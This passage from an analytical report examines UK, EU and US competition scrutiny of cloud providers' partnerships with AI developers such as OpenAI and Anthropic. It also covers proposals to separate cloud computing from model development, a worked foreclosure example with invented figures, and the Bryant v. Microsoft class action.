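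The two Anthropic cases failed on different parts of the test. Google's failed on control, because the CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and it had no board seat. It had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. The companies' staff were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on only one.

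Google's consultation rights came from a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal with Anthropic. An authority that relies on announcements can evidently miss terms directly relevant to control.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size tests for a UK merger investigation. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several terms that might have contributed to material influence, including consultation rights like Google's and Amazon's role as primary cloud provider. But Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA could find no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, so it is wrong to cite the case as a finding that Amazon had none.

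The share of supply test is also a poor fit for deals between a cloud provider and its customer, because it requires both companies to supply, or both to buy, the same kind of thing. Amazon and Anthropic both had models, but Amazon mattered to Anthropic for its chips and data centres, which Anthropic does not sell. A deal could meet neither size test even if it gave a cloud provider a great deal of power over a young developer.

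Both decisions also predate Anthropic's largest spending commitments, and the Amazon one covered only the first half of its original $8 billion investment.

### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise not to sue over the hiring, but it did not buy the company.

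Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's employees was ordinary recruitment. It said that each employee had chosen individually whether to accept an offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still owned Pi. In the UK Supreme Court's terms, Microsoft said it had acquired "bare assets", which any company can buy or hire separately, rather than an enterprise.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejects this argument. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", and need not be a company. The test is whether the acquirer can carry on those activities. AI models soon become obsolete unless people with the right expertise keep developing them, so the CMA regarded the team as the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a group with shared know-how, established projects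 and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring as many engineers one by one. The licence reinforced the finding, but the CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own.

Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA's jurisdiction depended on share of supply. The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Using UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024, it put the combined share at 60 to 70 per cent. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5 per cent, so without ChatGPT the total would have been at most 10 per cent and the deal would have failed this measure. Microsoft had acquired its influence over OpenAI in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review that acquisition, but the influence still gave the CMA jurisdiction over the Inflection deal.

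The CMA then considered whether losing Inflection as an independent competitor would harm customers for consumer chatbots or AI models. It found that Inflection was too weak a rival for its loss to harm them, and cleared the deal. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by visits, and its traffic was roughly flat in early 2024 while many competitors grew. Pi's distinguishing feature was its emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as much of a threat and could easily have copied many of the features Inflection was developing. None of the potential business customers who had considered Inflection's models found anything that made them more attractive than established rivals' models.

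| Deal | Date of decision | Relevant merger situation? | Finding on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No: no material influence | None |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | No realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No: too small on turnover and share of supply; material influence left undecided | None |
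| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No: no material influence | None |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No: material influence since 2019, but no later de facto control | None |

Even in the Inflection case, the CMA tested only horizontal effects, the harm that can follow when two competitors combine. It did not test whether Microsoft might use Azure to disadvantage other developers. A separation rule is meant to prevent that harm, and none of the five decisions contains a finding on it either way.

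### The European Commission and the member states

The European Commission also concluded that its merger rules did not cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In January 2024 it said it was checking whether it could review the investment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission could examine competition only if it first found a lasting change of control. That is harder to establish than material influence, which is enough under UK merger law, so a partnership can fall within the UK's rules but outside the EU's. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. She said the Commission was "closing this chapter" but that "the story is not over", as reported by Malay Mail (2024).

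The Commission could also use its antitrust rules, which apply to the conduct of dominant companies even without a change of control. It had sent questions to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March. Vestager's speech, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), mentions the risk of dominant companies blocking AI competitors' access to essential resources or preventing customers from switching. The Commission was now sending further questions about whether "certain exclusivity clauses" between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and said it was ready to answer more questions, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

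The Commission uses information requests to gather evidence, so sending one does not imply that it thought the clauses were illegal. Microsoft and OpenAI have since given up the main clauses, so a rule against exclusivity would change their partnership less now than it would have in 2024.

The Inflection deal was too small for the Commission to review automatically. Seven member states asked it to review the deal anyway under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission. The Commission had encouraged such requests before, when the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests. France made that request and five other countries joined it. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's decisions to accept those requests. The court held that a country cannot refer a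 deal it has no power to review under its own law.

All seven states then withdrew their Inflection requests, according to a Commission statement republished by IEU Monitoring. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that the deal fell below the Dutch notification thresholds and that it could not yet examine such deals. The CMA issued its Inflection decision the day after the court's judgment. The CMA therefore assessed the hiring deal's effects on competition but the Commission did not, for reasons unrelated to those effects.

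### Investigations of the clouds themselves

Authorities can avoid the question of who controls a developer by regulating the cloud provider directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act allows the Commission to designate a large platform as a "gatekeeper" and hold it to a list of rules. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should have this status, although neither met the law's usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish them in about twelve months. It also opened a third investigation into whether the rules, written mainly for consumer platforms, suited cloud computing.

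One of those rules bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which would be relevant to the information problem that FTC staff described. If the rule applied to AWS or Azure, Amazon or Microsoft could still develop models but could not improve them using non-public data from the rival developers it hosts. The Commission can order a structural remedy, such as selling part of a business, only after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules.

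The UK has a comparable regime. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. In July 2025, at the end of its cloud market investigation, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have this status in cloud services. The group's main concerns were egress fees, technical obstacles to switching and Microsoft's software licensing, all of which cloud providers could fix without giving up their stakes in AI developers.

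## How the evidence is used for and against separation

Conduct rules, like those in the EU and UK regimes, would let Amazon and Microsoft stay in both the cloud and model businesses. Supporters of separation doubt that such rules would be enough, because an authority has to detect and prove each violation. Their proposals differ considerably in what they would forbid and in how much they rely on the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence.

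### What the proposals would forbid

In June 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, raised the idea of separation with the FTC. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) asked the agency to "explore structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their commercial AI models, but did not draft a rule. They cited OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google Cloud as evidence that a new developer has to make a deal with a large technology company to get compute. They also cited a press report that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its internal teams, and argued that a cloud provider short of chips has an incentive to reserve them for its own models or for companies it has invested in. The rationing is good evidence of a shortage, but because it affected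 Microsoft's own teams, it does not show that Microsoft favored them over outside customers.

Vipra and Myers West expected separation to stop cloud providers from favouring their own models and from bundling compute with AI. They also thought it would reduce the pressure to release products before testing them properly. This last benefit seems doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other.

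A later policy page, the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, gives more specific options, including keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses. The institute also suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers, and barring foundation model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from other AI-related markets.

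*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), makes the fullest academic case for separation. It divides the industry into four layers (chips, cloud, models and applications) and proposes separating the cloud from the layers above it and treating computing capacity as a utility, like electricity. The historical precedent it draws on is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped US railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own freight over other shippers'.

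Supporters of separation mainly argue that it is easier to enforce than a rule requiring fair treatment. A regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden line of business, but it is much harder to see whether the company is treating its many customers fairly. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

Narechania and Sitaraman rely less on the partnerships than on how cloud companies have behaved elsewhere. Several software firms have complained that AWS copied their products, for example, and Microsoft threatened to cut off search engines that used its Bing data to train rival AI tools. In both cases, a platform owner was competing with its customers. The professors also discuss the risk that a cloud provider could withhold compute from a rival model developer, but neither example shows this happening.

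### Ramzanali's draft law

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is the only one of these proposals with legislative text, a sample federal bill. Twelve months after enactment, a cloud provider could no longer own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications. The ban would also cover software sold as an online service. A provider could still use AI to improve its own operations, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers. Cloud providers and the businesses covered by the ban could not share directors or staff. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the law, and anyone the law was meant to protect could sue for three times their losses.

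This goes well beyond separating cloud from model development. Amazon's online store uses AI models, so Amazon could not keep both the store and AWS even if it gave up its Nova models. Ramzanali confirms this in a later essay, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, which calls for Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses altogether.

The bill is less clear about minority stakes in developers. It defines control as 25 per cent of a company's shares, profits, assets on dissolution or board seats, or as control under the broader test the US government uses to review foreign investments. Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake in Anthropic and Google's 13.4 per cent stake are below the 25 per cent threshold. Amazon would remain below it even if it converted all its notes.

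The stakes might still count as a beneficial interest, which the bill defines as access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. FTC staff found that one cloud provider received weekly revenue figures, which would probably qualify as such information. But the definition would apparently let an investor without such access keep its shares. It might also make it illegal for a cloud provider that owns no shares in a customer to learn that customer's plans while hosting it. Ramzanali presumably did not mean to stop cloud providers from hosting AI developers, so the definition would need tightening.

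The paper makes more use of the partnerships than the earlier proposals do. It cites the investments, the FTC staff's findings on exclusivity and information sharing, and the preferential prices partners received. It also notes that in August 2025 customers could get the leading models as built-in services only on clouds with a financial stake in the developer. GPT-5 was available on Azure, Claude on AWS and Google Cloud, and Gemini on Google Cloud.

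That pattern has weakened, because OpenAI and Anthropic can now both sell on all three clouds. However, all three clouds have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which might worry a new developer trying to compete with it.

Ramzanali also cites a case from the FTC staff report in which a cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a large AI partner. This is the closest any of the proposals comes to an example of foreclosure. But staff did not establish that the provider favored its partner because the start-up competed with it, and the chip shortage could explain the decision just as well.

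### When would refusing a rival pay?

A cloud provider that refuses to serve its partner's rival gives up a paying customer. Anyone who argues that it would refuse anyway has to show that it would gain more through the partner than it would lose in cloud sales. An example with invented figures shows what that comparison depends on.

Suppose a cloud provider owns 27 per cent of a model developer and also rents compute to that developer's rival. If it refuses to serve the rival, it loses $100 million in cloud sales and, at a 30 per cent profit margin, $30 million in profit.

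The rival cannot find enough compute elsewhere and loses $200 million in sales. Customers move 40 per cent of that business, or $80 million, to the partner. The partner makes a 50 per cent margin on it, or $40 million, and the cloud provider's share of that profit is $10.8 million. Refusing to supply the rival leaves the provider $19.2 million worse off.

| Invented case | Gain through the partner | Lost cloud profit | Net effect of refusing |
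|---|---|---|---|
| 27 per cent stake, capacity left idle | $10.8 million | $30 million | –$19.2 million |
| Full ownership, capacity left idle | $40 million | $30 million | +$10 million |
| 27 per cent stake, capacity resold at the same margin | $10.8 million | $0 | +$10.8 million |

If the capacity would otherwise sit idle, refusing to supply a rival is profitable only if the cloud provider owns more than 75 per cent of its partner. With a 27 per cent stake, refusal would be unprofitable even if every customer the rival lost went to the partner.

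When other customers are waiting for the same chips, however, the provider can refuse the rival and lose nothing, so even a small stake makes refusal profitable. In this example, the provider breaks even if it resells about 64 per cent of the capacity. The chip shortage is therefore important to the argument for separation, although it could also innocently explain why start-ups did not get chips.

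Equity is also not the only way a provider can profit from its partner's sales. Suppose the partner pays the provider 20 per cent of its revenue, the share that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft. The provider now gets $16 million of the $80 million in new sales, plus 27 per cent of the $24 million profit that remains. Its gain rises to about $22.5 million, more than double what it was. A ban on equity alone would leave most of that incentive in place. (A cap on total payments, like the one Microsoft agreed to in April 2026, would reduce the incentive if the partner was going to reach the cap anyway.)

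A cloud provider can gain from disadvantaging rivals of an AI lab it has invested in even if it has no voting rights in the lab. Non-voting shares still give it part of the lab's profit, and it can hurt the rivals because it supplies their compute. The UK finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic therefore does not establish whether Google would gain by disadvantaging Anthropic's competitors.

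The full-ownership case resembles the position of a cloud provider with its own models, such as Google with Gemini. Such a provider can have the incentive even without a shortage, but only if enough of the rival's customers switch to its model. In the example, more than 30 per cent of the lost sales would have to go to that model, so a provider whose model few people want would gain little.

The example also leaves out two effects that could make a refusal less profitable. A rival that can move quickly to another cloud may lose few sales, so the partner would gain little. Other customers might hear about the refusal and take their business elsewhere. To apply the test to Microsoft or Amazon, an authority would need their real margins, spare capacity and evidence of where customers go when they leave a developer. No authority has published such a calculation for these partnerships.

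### The case against separation

The partnerships paid for some of the strongest competitors to the cloud providers' own models. Google helped fund Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Gemini, and Amazon funded it while developing Nova. If a separation law had been in force in 2019, OpenAI would have had to find its first $1 billion and its supercomputer somewhere other than Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* calls OpenAI's claim that it needs private capital to compete with Google, Amazon and Meta persuasive as "textbook economics". But it adds that the companies able to finance AI on this scale already dominate technology markets.

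This argument is stronger for the early deals than for the recent ones, because both developers have since found other sources of money and no longer depend on cloud providers for capital as they once did. A new developer might still depend on them, and a ban on investment by cloud providers would cut off that capital to new developers as well as to Anthropic.

Opponents can also point out that the tightest restrictions ended without a separation order. According to Bloomberg Law, Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models had helped its cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, but Microsoft agreed to give up that right. Both developers now use several clouds. If large developers can negotiate an end to exclusivity, the case for breaking up their suppliers is weaker.

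But Microsoft made both concessions while competition authorities were investigating it, so they can't be credited to the market alone. Microsoft also keeps its shares in OpenAI and its licence to OpenAI's technology, and Amazon has acquired an exclusive right over Frontier. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic won also don't show what a small developer could negotiate.

No competition authority has found that the partnerships harmed competition, which weakens any claim that the harm is established. The lack of such a finding is weaker evidence that the deals are harmless, because neither the FTC study nor the merger reviews of the partnerships reached a decision on that question.

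Separation could also end useful technical cooperation. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that designing chips and cloud systems together may bring real benefits, and would let a regulator leave those two layers joined. They admit that it is hard to tell a company's technical reasons for integration from its commercial ones. The same difficulty arises between cloud computing and model development, where cloud providers and developers have worked together on chips for training models. Contracts between independent companies could preserve some of this cooperation, though perhaps not all.

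A badly drawn rule might even reduce the supply of compute. Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, which companies keep for their own use, so Meta could train models in its own data centres as long as it did not rent them out. Google could in principle comply by keeping its chips for Gemini and closing its cloud to outsiders, including Anthropic. It would more likely sell the cloud business because it is so valuable, but it might want to keep some of the data centres.

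The bill also sets no minimum company size, on the grounds that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market. It would therefore apply to new suppliers as well as the big three. SpaceX's AI arm, which trains its own models and has agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, would have to give up one or the other. If it stopped renting out capacity, Anthropic would lose one of its main alternatives to the large clouds.

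Ramzanali disputes that a break-up would hurt shareholders. Shareholders would exchange part of one company for shares or cash of similar value, and some investors think the cloud businesses would be worth more alone. A stand-alone AWS might also attract customers who don't want to buy from a competitor. This argument reasonably addresses the financial cost, but not the engineering work needed to divide systems that the companies built to work together.

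### Lesser remedies

Under a non-discrimination duty, a cloud provider could keep its models and its stakes in AI labs, but it would have to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service. Ramzanali's bill includes such a duty alongside separation, and specifically bars providers from giving affiliated companies priority when capacity is scarce. In the invented example, this would forbid the refusal when a minority stake makes refusing profitable.

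Deciding which customers are similar is the hard part. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, and no start-up can offer that. A regulator would have to judge whether Anthropic's better terms reflect the size of its order or Amazon's stake in it. Ramzanali's bill avoids part of this problem by banning volume discounts, along with free cloud credits. Under the bill, start-ups would lose the credits many rely on, and large developers would have less reason to make the long commitments that help pay for new data centres.

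Narechania and Sitaraman regard a non-discrimination rule on its own as second best to separation, because it is hard to police. But they would also want one after a separation, since an independent AWS could still choose its customers and charge some of them prohibitive prices.

**Information barriers** would stop staff who handle a developer's confidential data from passing it to colleagues who build competing models. Ramzanali's bill also includes a version of this rule, which would bar cloud providers from using non-public information about their customers' cloud use for anything except providing and improving cloud services. Such a rule would directly address the strongest evidence in the FTC staff report, which concerns the flow of sensitive information, without requiring anyone to sell anything. But it would be hard to enforce against engineers who spend their working day at a partner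 company and then return to their own, because they cannot easily forget what they have learned about training a model.

Separating cloud computing from model development would not prevent exclusive contracts. A cloud company with no models and no shares in any developer could still pay OpenAI to use only its servers, or to sell a product only through its cloud. Ramzanali's list of forbidden practices does not mention such contracts. A direct ban on them would cover Amazon's rights over Frontier, but it would not stop a provider from quietly favouring its own models.

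Portability and interoperability rules would make it cheaper to leave a cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API across providers, so that a developer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Ramzanali would make data transfers free and require open standards where they exist. Easier switching would weaken the incentive for foreclosure, since a provider gains little by refusing a rival that can quickly move to another cloud. In a chip shortage, however, other clouds may have no room for the rival.

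### Bryant v. Microsoft

In 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action against Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, describes Microsoft as a direct competitor of OpenAI that also controlled OpenAI's supply of compute. The subscribers allege that the exclusivity clause kept OpenAI short of compute, which limited how much service it could offer and kept ChatGPT's price higher or its quality lower. They say that during a price war in February 2025, OpenAI's prices per token (the small pieces of text that models process) reached 100 to 200 times those of its competitors. They also asked for "divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, a rare attempt to obtain separation through a court.

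The subscribers allege that Microsoft withheld computing power from its own partner, OpenAI, whereas most supporters of separation worry that a cloud provider will withhold it from its partner's rivals. Both could be true at different times, but Microsoft had a reason not to limit OpenAI's supply, because it was entitled to a portion of OpenAI's profits.

The price comparison is weak evidence on its own. Models differ in size and quality, so a large gap in price per token may not be caused by a shortage of compute. February 2025 was also the month after Microsoft gave up exclusive supply. The exclusivity clause could still have been affecting prices, since new data centres take time to build, but the plaintiffs would have to separate that effect from other influences on prices.

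Microsoft responded in December 2025 with motions to dismiss the case and to send it to arbitration (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). It called the claims devoid of fact and economic sense, and said the subscribers were trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use. The subscribers replied in January that Microsoft had no right to force them into arbitration, according to Law360's case summary, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*.

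At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft argued that the injury alleged by ChatGPT subscribers was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The subscribers had paid OpenAI, so any restraint by Microsoft could affect them only through OpenAI's decisions about price and quality.

Judge P. Casey Pitts later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The word "trimmed" implies that another part of the suit survived.

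On a motion to dismiss, a US judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. The ruling therefore went against the subscribers' antitrust theory without determining whether exclusivity affected ChatGPT's price. Even if the subscribers had won, a break-up would have been a large remedy for the harm they described, because the alleged cause was one contract clause and Microsoft had given up exclusive supply before they sued.
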